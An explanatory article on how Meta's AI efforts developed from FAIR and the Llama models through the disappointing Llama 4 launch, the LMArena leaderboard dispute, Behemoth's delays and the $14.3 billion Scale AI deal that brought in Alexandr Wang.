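# How Meta assembled Superintelligence Labs and rebuilt its AI stack before Muse Spark

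## Meta's AI work before 2025, and how a large language model is made

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has run an AI research group since 2013. On 30 June 2025 it announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), for all its AI research, model and product teams. MSL released its first large language model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had spent nine months rebuilding its "AI stack from the ground up". The old stack had produced Llama, a family of models that Meta gave away. The fourth generation of Llama, released in April 2025, disappointed developers and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

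### A research lab and a product group

Meta's research group, FAIR, was originally called Facebook AI Research and is now called Fundamental AI Research. According to Meta's history of the group, Zuckerberg went to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to recruit researchers. He chose Yann LeCun, a New York University professor already famous for his work on neural networks, to run FAIR. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that LeCun's first question about the job was whether Facebook would open-source the lab's work, and that he liked the answer. Dartmouth's biographical page, *Yann LeCun*, lists him as FAIR's director until 2017 and Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025.

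FAIR worked much like a university department, publishing papers and code on object recognition and translation. Meta used AI mostly out of sight, to recommend posts and moderate content, and nobody was planning a chatbot for the public. FAIR's first widely noticed attempt at one was Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, which it released as a demonstration in November 2022. Scientists were appalled when Galactica cited papers that did not exist, and Meta's researchers took it down after three days, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

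FAIR researchers spent that winter on another model, LLaMA (later Llama), which Meta released on 24 February 2023. The following Monday, Zuckerberg announced a separate product group for generative AI, which is AI that produces text or images. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple, would lead the group and report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, while researchers on longer-term work stayed outside it. Al-Dahle told Goldman that his job was to develop state-of-the-art models and get them into products "at record speed".

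The Llama name covers work by two organisations. In a November 2025 post, summarised in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025), LeCun said that a small FAIR team in Paris made the first Llama and the product group made Llama 2, 3 and 4. He had an interest in distancing FAIR from Llama 4, but Meta's own history also credits FAIR with the first model. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the same part of the company as the product group, but the two remained separate groups with different jobs.

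### Why Meta gave the weights away

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers set during its training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for their own purposes. If the public can download that file, the model has open weights. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is available only through its maker's service.

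Meta was cautious after Galactica. Its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the model only to researchers, under a noncommercial licence, and the company would judge their applications case by case. Within weeks somebody leaked the weights, and two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the potential for fraud and malware. Meta's leaders were also surprised by how many developers wanted the model, LeCun told Goldman. They debated the next release in weekly calls. Some executives asked how Meta could charge for a product that customers had come to expect free, and who would be responsible if someone used the model for hacking. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, then head of FAIR, argued for release. Zuckerberg sided with them, and on 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, free for research and commercial use.

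His reasons for giving the weights away were mainly commercial. People reach Meta's apps through phones and app stores that Apple and Google control, and those companies' rules had limited what Meta could build for years. He did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Free weights would also cost Meta far less than OpenAI, because OpenAI sells access to its models and Meta makes its money elsewhere. Outside developers would also find improvements that Meta could use. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, suggested another motive, which was that no rival could control the market for good models if they were free.

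Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that the policy was hard to justify on purely economic grounds. Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion in 2024. The Open Source Initiative, which coined "open source", objected to Meta's use of the term because Meta kept its training data secret and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. "Open weights" is more accurate. Outside developers improve the model they find most useful, so Meta would benefit from their work only as long as Llama was the free model they preferred.

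### Pretraining: from text to a base model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It predicts the next token from the ones before it. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model does this over an enormous body of text. The training software compares its predictions with the tokens that came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more likely.

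*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes the process in unusual detail. Meta's team gathered text from the web and other sources up to the end of 2023. It removed duplicates, adult sites and pages with a lot of personal information, then used classifiers to select the better pages. Roughly half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was multilingual text. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces the base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but continues text and does not yet follow instructions.

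Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one an addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. For Llama 3, that gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The Llama Team reports the same figure, almost fifty times the compute used for the largest Llama 2 model.

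To avoid ending such a run with a model of the wrong size, developers first train many small models and fit a curve, called a scaling law, that predicts how performance improves with compute. The Llama Team's small runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs, so the largest used nearly 4,000 times less compute than the run they were meant to predict. Extrapolating the curve gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what the team then built. The team also forecast the large model's score on a set of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

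A company pays to train a model once but pays to run it for every question, so the best size for training is not always the best size for use. Following this idea, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained the first Llama models, which were fairly small, on far more text than the accepted scaling laws prescribed. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most tests.

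A mixture of experts is another way to reduce the computation a model needs. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters that are used for every token, plus 16 experts of 10 billion each, for a total of 170 billion. If the router picks two experts per token, only 30 billion parameters are used for that token, and processing it takes about as much computation as in a dense model of 30 billion. The computer still has to hold all 170 billion in memory. Such models are also harder to train, which is why the Llama Team kept a dense design for Llama 3. Meta switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient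 fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

### Post-training, reinforcement learning and reasoning

Post-training is the further training that makes a base model useful. For Llama 3, the process was fairly simple. The team trained the model on instructions paired with good responses. It also had the model write several answers to a question and kept the best for further training. And it used pairs of answers, in which people had preferred one to the other, to train the model to give the kind of answer they preferred.

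In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a program or another model scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People don't have to write example answers, which matters when the tasks are too hard or too numerous for them. The Llama Team chose not to use these methods for Llama 3 because they tended to be "less stable and harder to scale".

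RL has become closely tied to test-time reasoning, the computation a finished model spends on a question before it answers. The model's parameters no longer change, but it writes out intermediate steps and may try an approach and drop it. More steps often give better answers, but they also require more computation and keep the user waiting. Training can act on that trade-off directly. Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026) reports that Meta's RL for Muse Spark rewarded correct answers and subtracted a penalty for thinking time. Meta can also have several copies of the model reason in parallel, which adds computation without adding much delay.

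### What "AI stack" covers

The stack is everything needed to make and run a model: the data, the model's design, the training software, and the chips and data centres. Llama 3's largest model trained on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at once. Meta's engineers had to split the model across the chips, synchronise them and save the model's state often enough to recover from breakdowns. Faulty chips and faulty chip memory alone interrupted the work 220 times. Even after tuning, the chips did useful calculation at only 38 to 43% of their theoretical peak. Software changes that raise this percentage yield a better model from the same hardware, as does a cleaner dataset or a better design.

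Meta's claim to have rebuilt its stack is mainly about the upper layers. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta named improvements to the model's architecture, the optimization (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the selection of data, together with a new RL pipeline. Chips and data centres are not among the improvements listed. Meta's longer technical post on launch day, *Introducing Muse Spark: Scaling Towards Personal Superintelligence* (2026), describes investments across the "entire stack", from research to its Hyperion data centre, as support for the larger models still to come.

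### Llama's position at the end of 2024

Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored in a set way. When Meta released the 405-billion-parameter model as Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the Llama Team published its scores beside those of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 4 and the leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Weights | MMLU (general knowledge) | HumanEval (coding) | MATH (school mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) |
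|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 87.3 | 89.0 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Nemotron 4 340B | open | 82.6 | 73.2 | 41.1 | not given |
| GPT-4o | closed | 89.1 | 90.2 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 89.9 | 92.0 | 71.1 | 59.4 |

Llama was well ahead of the open model and within a few points of the closed ones, except on the science questions, where Claude led it by eight points. These are Meta's own measurements, and benchmark scores can mislead, as an experiment by the Llama Team shows. Late in pretraining, the team gave its smallest model the practice problems that accompany GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and the model's score on that test rose by 24%. The same problems made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model's score. The team says it kept such practice sets out of the late-stage data for the released models.

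Developers' use of Llama is better evidence of its standing. By November 2024 they had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that over 90% of the open models then in use derived from Llama. Meta was already training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

Meta lost its lead among open-weight models to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, in the winter before Llama 4's release in April 2025. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and those of R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. V3 was a mixture of experts, and DeepSeek had trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. Meta had judged both methods too unstable for Llama 3.

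## Llama 4: the April 2025 release and the delayed Behemoth model

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025, less than three months after DeepSeek published R1. The Information reported that Meta had repeatedly delayed the launch because the model fell short of the company's expectations. When someone on Threads asked why Llama 4 had come out on a weekend, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready," according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

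### What Meta released and claimed

Meta released two models for developers to download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which it was still training. All three are mixtures of experts and accept images as well as text. The figures below come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), except Maverick's context window, which comes from The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any single token. The context window is the amount of text it can process at once.

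| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Context window | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens | open weights |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens | open weights |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | 16 | not given | in training |

Their small active parameter counts made Scout and Maverick cheap to run. Maverick's expert layers send each token to a shared expert and one of 128 others, so the model uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token. Scout, when compressed to four bits per parameter, fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip. This efficiency suited Meta's own products. People using a consumer app "don't want to wait half a minute to get an answer", Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025).

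Meta said Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and matched DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. An "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by public vote. Meta also said Behemoth, still unfinished, already outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

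Meta first used Behemoth to train the smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that came next in the text. Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in pretraining, so Behemoth's own training already required most of the calculations needed for distillation.

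Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each doing 390 trillion operations a second, and gathered more than 30 trillion tokens for the Llama 4 models, about double the Llama 3 total. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about a third more than the largest Llama 3 model took, and those chips would need about seven weeks to do it.

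Meta also took up reinforcement learning (RL), which the Llama Team had avoided a year earlier. Its engineers found that too much training on example answers limited how much a model could explore during RL. They removed more than half of the examples for the smaller models as too easy, and 95% of them for Behemoth. Llama 4 had no reasoning model comparable to R1, but Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel at the end of April that one would "come out at some point".

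### The Maverick on the leaderboard

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena and now as Arena, began in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. A simple average of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from pairwise contests. Each model gets a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

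P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes, and one 17 points ahead about 52%. The site's software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. The method also works for models that have never been compared directly, provided that a chain of other comparisons connects them and that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance.

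Maverick's LMArena score of 1417 put it second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed that Meta, in the small print of its materials, described the version on LMArena as "optimized for conversationality". Nobody outside Meta could download that version. Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and changed its policies. The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

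LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder found that the experimental Maverick consistently gave longer answers in them, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena's optional style control setting estimates how much length and formatting contribute to a model's wins and subtracts that amount. With the setting on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

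The Maverick version that developers could download did far worse, ranking 32nd on 12 April after LMArena added it to the leaderboard. The thirty-place gap overstates the difference in quality, because many mid-table models had nearly the same score. The Decoder also pointed out that Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, ranked above two versions of Claude Sonnet popular with developers.

Zuckerberg did not dispute any of this when Dwarkesh Patel raised the ranking. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He argued that such benchmarks are easy to game and that optimising for them had led Meta's products astray, so the company now judged its models by how much people valued them in its Meta AI assistant. However, Meta had listed the tuned version's score of 1417 among the highlights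 at the top of its announcement. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who had been impressed by the score, told The Verge that it was "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that earned it.

### Private testing before the launch

At the end of April, Singh and colleagues published a study of the whole LMArena leaderboard. They sampled contests from between January and March 2025 and identified the unreleased models. Meta had 27 in March alone, the most of any company, while Google had ten over the whole period. Meta's total was 43 when LMArena's separate leaderboard for image tasks was included.

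A company that tests many versions can publish only the best score. Every score contains some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes, and the highest of several scores will usually contain more good luck than a typical one. Singh and colleagues put this as an inequality. If β̂ₖ is the measured skill of version k, and a company tests N versions of equal underlying skill, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ] for N ≥ 2

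The best of several scores is, on average, higher than any single score, even though no version is actually better. To see how large the effect might be, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

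Arena disputed much of this. It said the identical copies' scores did not really differ, because each had a margin of error of about 20 points and the ranges overlapped. It also said any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024. Picking the best score, Arena argued, gave only a small benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. An 11-point lead raises a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to less than 52%.

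The overlapping margins of error don't make the leaderboard reliable, because a company that keeps only its best result is exploiting random variation. Arena's point about the size of the gain is stronger, because Singh and colleagues' estimates are inconsistent. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Most of them worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Willison thought Arena hadn't addressed the main issue, which was that companies could test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw the low scores. Arena did promise one relevant change. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

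Private tests also give companies data. A company that connects its model directly to LMArena sees every prompt that visitors send to the model. When Cohere went from one test version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI rather than human voters, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard.

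This evidence does not show how much private testing helped Maverick. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's versions but could not see their scores, and they had no evidence that Meta trained on the prompts. Zuckerberg said his team deliberately tuned a model for the leaderboard, which explains a large gap more easily than luck does. The second-place Maverick was also not publicly available, which conflicts with Arena's statement that it only ever published results for publicly available models.

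### How the released models performed

Llama 4 did reasonably well on more conventional tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines seven of them into an index. Maverick at first scored 49 and Scout 36, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below Maverick. After the company began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", Scout's score rose to 43 and Maverick's to 50. Maverick was also one of the cheapest models of its quality, at a median price of 24 cents per million input tokens. But it still trailed V3, which developers could already download for free.

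The long context window was a bigger disappointment. Fiction.live, a storytelling site, tests how well models understand long stories, with questions that require them, for example, to follow changes over time or to separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. With stories of 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly. Maverick answered 28.1% correctly and Scout 15.6%, although Scout's advertised window was more than eighty times that length.

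Meta had run easier tests, which measured whether Scout could retrieve a single fact from a very long text and how well it predicted the next token in 10 million tokens of code. Neither task requires a model to combine many pieces of information. Meta had also trained Scout with a context of only 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to extend that about fortyfold.

Al-Dahle, who still ran the product group, attributed the mixed results to the companies hosting the models. He wrote that Meta had released Llama 4 as soon as it was ready and that the hosts would need several days to get their software working properly. That could explain why the same model did better on one service than on another, but not the LMArena ranking, because the two Mavericks were different models.

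Al-Dahle also denied a more serious accusation. According to a rumour, Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions that benchmarks use, so that the models could score well by remembering the answers. He wrote that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". No evidence for the rumour has emerged.

LeCun reopened the subject in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta to start his own company. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the Financial Times, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That is not the same as training on the answers, the older charge, though people have sometimes read his remark as a confession to it. His account fits what Meta had already admitted about LMArena, and if he was right, the practice extended to other benchmarks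 too. But by his own account he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was not a close witness. His new company is also a bet against large language models, which he calls a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

### Behemoth slips

Behemoth could still have restored Llama's reputation. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that it would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", though he admitted that Meta had not worked out how an ordinary developer would use a model that large. Meta originally planned to release it in April, at its first conference for AI developers, then moved the internal target to June. In mid-May, Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) reported a further delay to the autumn or later.

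Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth significantly, according to people familiar with the matter. Some staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier models to justify a release, and others worried that it would fall short of Meta's public claims. Meta declined to comment and had never publicly committed to a release date. OpenAI and Anthropic were also behind with their largest models at the time, so a delay alone did not show that Meta's engineers had made unusual mistakes.

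By July, Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because of "poor internal performance", according to a New York Times report cited by Analytics India Magazine. The teams working on it stopped running tests after Meta announced MSL on 30 June. Senior members of the new division had also discussed developing a closed model instead. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* reported that a Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it planned to keep releasing leading open models, but added that it had not released everything it developed in the past.

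### One outlet's technical post-mortem

The most detailed explanation of the failure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In July 2025, *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) listed four probable causes: the attention mechanism, the routing of tokens to experts, the training data and the management of experiments. The article introduces the list with "we believe", and Meta has not confirmed the technical details.

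**Chunked attention.** Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In the standard form, each token can draw on all of them, so the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, and doubling the length takes about four times the computation. Chunked attention splits the text into fixed-size blocks and limits each token to earlier tokens in its own block. With 32,000 tokens in four blocks of 8,000, the number of pairs falls from about 512 million to about 128 million. The saving grows with length, so the method appealed to Meta, which wanted very long context windows.

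The problem arises at the boundaries between blocks. Token 8,001 begins a new block, so it cannot attend to token 8,000 or anything before it. A reasoning model depends on its earlier steps, and its reasoning can easily run past the end of a block, leaving the next step without direct access to them. Some of Behemoth's layers did use attention across the whole text and could carry information over the boundary, but Patel and colleagues thought there were too few of them. Other developers avoid the sudden break by using a sliding window, in which each token attends to a fixed number of the tokens just before it. Patel and colleagues also believed that Meta lacked the long-context tests that would have exposed the problem early.

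In its announcement, Meta described a design that interleaves two kinds of attention layer, but it did not mention chunks. The poor Fiction.live scores are limited evidence about Behemoth because they come from Scout and Maverick, and Patel and colleagues said these smaller models had avoided some of Behemoth's design flaws.

**Expert-choice routing.** The router in a mixture of experts gives every pairing of a token and an expert a score. Most developers use token choice, in which each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for it. Every token then gets the same amount of processing, but some experts may be overloaded while others get too little training. Expert choice reverses the selection, so that each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores for it. With T tokens, E experts and an average of K experts per token, each expert takes

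N = K × T / E

tokens. For a batch of 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and one expert per token on average, N is 8,000. Every expert has the same amount of work, which keeps all the chips busy. The drawback is that several experts may pick the same token while other tokens get little attention, and the model may generalise less well as a result.

The method causes more trouble when the trained model generates text. During training, an expert picks its 8,000 tokens from all 128,000, including tokens that come later in a text. Those later tokens don't exist yet when the model is writing, and because it produces one token at a time for each user, an expert has only a handful to choose from. Every token in a long chain of reasoning is written under these conditions, which are unlike anything in training.

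For this reason, developers who use expert choice usually finish training with token choice. Patel and colleagues say that Meta switched Behemoth partway through training, and that the drop in performance left it clearly worse than a model trained with token choice from the start. Meta has publicly described Maverick's routing but not Behemoth's, so SemiAnalysis is the only source for this claim.

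Meta had relied on public collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. According to Patel and colleagues, it switched to its own web crawl in the middle of Behemoth's training. They considered the new source better in principle, but Meta had never tested its cleaning process at that scale, and the team struggled to remove junk and duplicates. A model trained on the same page many times memorizes it, which uses up training without improving the model's reasoning. Patel and colleagues add that Meta, unlike other leading labs, did not train on YouTube, where lecture transcripts contain hours of step-by-step explanations. Meta has said only that its data included text, images and video. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data company, for $14.3 billion, which Patel and colleagues interpret as a direct response to these problems.

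Before a large training run, developers normally test each new idea separately on small models and then on larger ones. Patel and colleagues say that the Llama 4 team had competing research directions and nobody to choose between them, and that some design changes went into the model without proper testing. In its announcement, Meta had presented a new method for transferring settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones. Such a method can keep a large run stable, but it doesn't show whether a design change such as chunked attention is a good idea.

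Meta has since confirmed part of this last point. In *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth said a lab needs some people improving its current model and others exploring entirely new approaches. He said Llama 3 had used up all of Meta's future ideas, and in making it the company had "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When work on Llama 4 began, Meta was behind on reasoning and mixtures of experts. Bosworth said the company had not noticed at the time because it was not paying enough attention.

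LeCun said that the product teams had ignored FAIR's new ideas in favour of what was safe and proven, whereas Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe a team that adopted too many untested ones. Both explanations fit Bosworth's account, in which Meta played safe with Llama 3 and DeepSeek then showed what the riskier methods could do. With Llama 4, Meta had to adopt several of those methods at once, without the years of preparation that its competitors had.

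### Zuckerberg's reaction

Zuckerberg said publicly at the end of April 2025 that he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 models. Two weeks later, Dow Jones reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress on Behemoth and were considering major changes in the AI product group. LeCun said in January 2026 that Zuckerberg was "really upset", "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Bosworth gave a milder account, saying that Zuckerberg came to see AI as the foundation of the company rather than one of several bets, and personally took charge of finding the researchers and computing power.

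Zuckerberg chose Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, to lead the new effort. He sensed that Meta was falling behind in the AI race and settled on Wang to rescue it, according to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, the May 2026 podcast episode in which Wang first spoke about the job.

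## The $14.3 billion Scale AI deal

On 12 June 2025 Meta finalised a deal to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang left Scale to lead Meta's AI work. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were due to go with him, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

### What Scale AI sold

Wang co-founded Scale in 2016 to label data. A model that recognises objects learns from examples that people have marked with the right answer. A company building self-driving cars, for instance, needs street pictures with every pedestrian outlined. Scale hired low-wage workers around the world to categorise data, as Albergotti explains in *Meta’s $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* (2025).

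Developers of language models instead wanted people to grade their models' answers for post-training. Wang saw this demand early because he lived with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during the pandemic. As models improved, grading their answers took more knowledge, so Scale recruited contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees. An annotation could cost as much as $100, according to *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Ada Derana. Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) tested models.

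Most leading AI developers were Scale customers. Google, the largest, spent about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue of $870 million. Meta was another big customer, and The Information's *What Meta Gains From Scale CEO Alex Wang* (2025) also lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Customers often had to show Scale their data and unreleased products to get useful work. Scale also labelled data for self-driving car companies and the US government.

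### The price and the terms

Dividing the price by the share gives the value that the deal put on Scale:

$14.3 billion / 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

That was about twice its 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion. Scale passed Meta's money on to its shareholders and to staff with vested equity, meaning shares or options they had already earned, although a startup that sells new shares normally keeps the money. The recipients also kept their existing holdings. The Information's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* (2025) names the investment firms Accel, Index Ventures, Founders Fund and Greenoaks among those due large payouts. Wang's cash and equity in the deal were worth more than $5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s ‘AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025).

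The cash went to Scale's shareholders rather than into the company, so Meta's 49% stake covered only the existing business. At the 2024 valuation that stake would have cost $6.8 billion, about $7.5 billion less than Meta paid. Growth explains some of the difference. Scale forecast revenue of $2 billion for 2025, and during the talks The Decoder mentioned a potential valuation of up to $25 billion, at which 49% would have cost about $12.3 billion. On these rough figures, Meta paid between $2 billion and $7.5 billion for things other than the shares, chiefly Wang. The $2 billion figure is probably too low, since a $25 billion valuation would have been hard to justify if customers like Google left.

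Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, and Meta (2025) told regulators in its quarterly report that it did not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. But Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported, citing a person familiar with the terms, that Meta would transfer its voting rights to him. If that account is right, Wang gained voting control of Scale, which he had not had before, as he left to work for Meta. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive.

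The talks started in mid-April, according to TipRanks's summary of a report by Cory Weinberg in The Information. Zuckerberg suggested an investment of $5 billion in early May, and Wang later countered with $20 billion. They settled closer to Wang's number, though the summary does not give the size of the stake behind either offer. According to the headline in The Information, Meta agreed to pay up and then wanted more for its money. Meta had already been talking to Scale for about two weeks when Zuckerberg said at the end of April that he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 models.

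### Why buy part of a company to hire one person?

A salary alone would probably not have persuaded Wang to leave Scale. Much of his wealth was in the company, and his departure could hurt its other investors, who had been describing it as likely to go public. The deal gave them cash and let them keep a stake in Scale. Buying the whole company would have cost Meta far more and made it responsible for all of Scale's staff and lawsuits.

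Other large companies had already hired startups' leaders without buying the startups. In 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, along with some of his colleagues, and Inflection's investors got an immediate return. Amazon hired key people from Adept AI in a similar arrangement. Google rehired Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, and paid to license the company's technology, with millions going to its investors. Meta's deal was unusual because Meta bought nearly half of Scale and left almost all of its staff in place.

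Regulators find such deals harder to block because they are not acquisitions, as Goldman (2025) notes in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*. Buying non-voting shares also avoids the US requirement to notify the antitrust agencies in advance and wait 30 days, which normally applies to purchases of large blocks of voting shares. Meta finalised the Scale deal within a week of the first press reports about it.

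Press reports said that Meta had deliberately limited its role in Scale to avoid the attention of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and the case was still undecided that summer. Judge James Boasberg ruled in Meta's favour in November 2025. Meta took only a minority stake in Scale, but Dan Primack, the business editor of Axios, pointed out that US regulators can also review deals that do not give the buyer control.

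Meta said the deal would deepen its work with Scale on producing data and bring in Wang for its "superintelligence efforts". Its statement did not mention antitrust, so that motive remains an inference from the deal's structure, its timing and unnamed sources. There is stronger evidence that Meta mainly wanted Wang. Newsio's *A frustrated Zuckerberg makes his biggest AI bet* (2025) reports that people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Zuckerberg was so frustrated with Meta's position in AI that he would spend billions to persuade Wang to join.

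### The choice of Wang

Wang had built a business that supplied AI researchers with training data, but he was not a researcher himself. Meta was now asking him to lead people who had spent their careers training models. He would have to choose between their ideas, which SemiAnalysis thought nobody had done for Llama 4. LeCun, who had to report to him, later complained to the Financial Times that Wang had no research experience.

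Zuckerberg had also tried to recruit Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. CNBC reported that Meta sought to buy Sutskever's startup, Safe Superintelligence, and that he refused. Goldman cites a venture capitalist who had heard of three cases in which Meta made very large pay offers and still lost the candidates to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Wang knew a great deal about training data, which was becoming more important. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks and reliable ways to score the results, and experts have to write many of them. His customers included nearly all the top AI companies, so he had an unusually wide view of the industry. Albergotti thought Wang understood the industry "perhaps better than most" and expected the deal to help Meta recruit.

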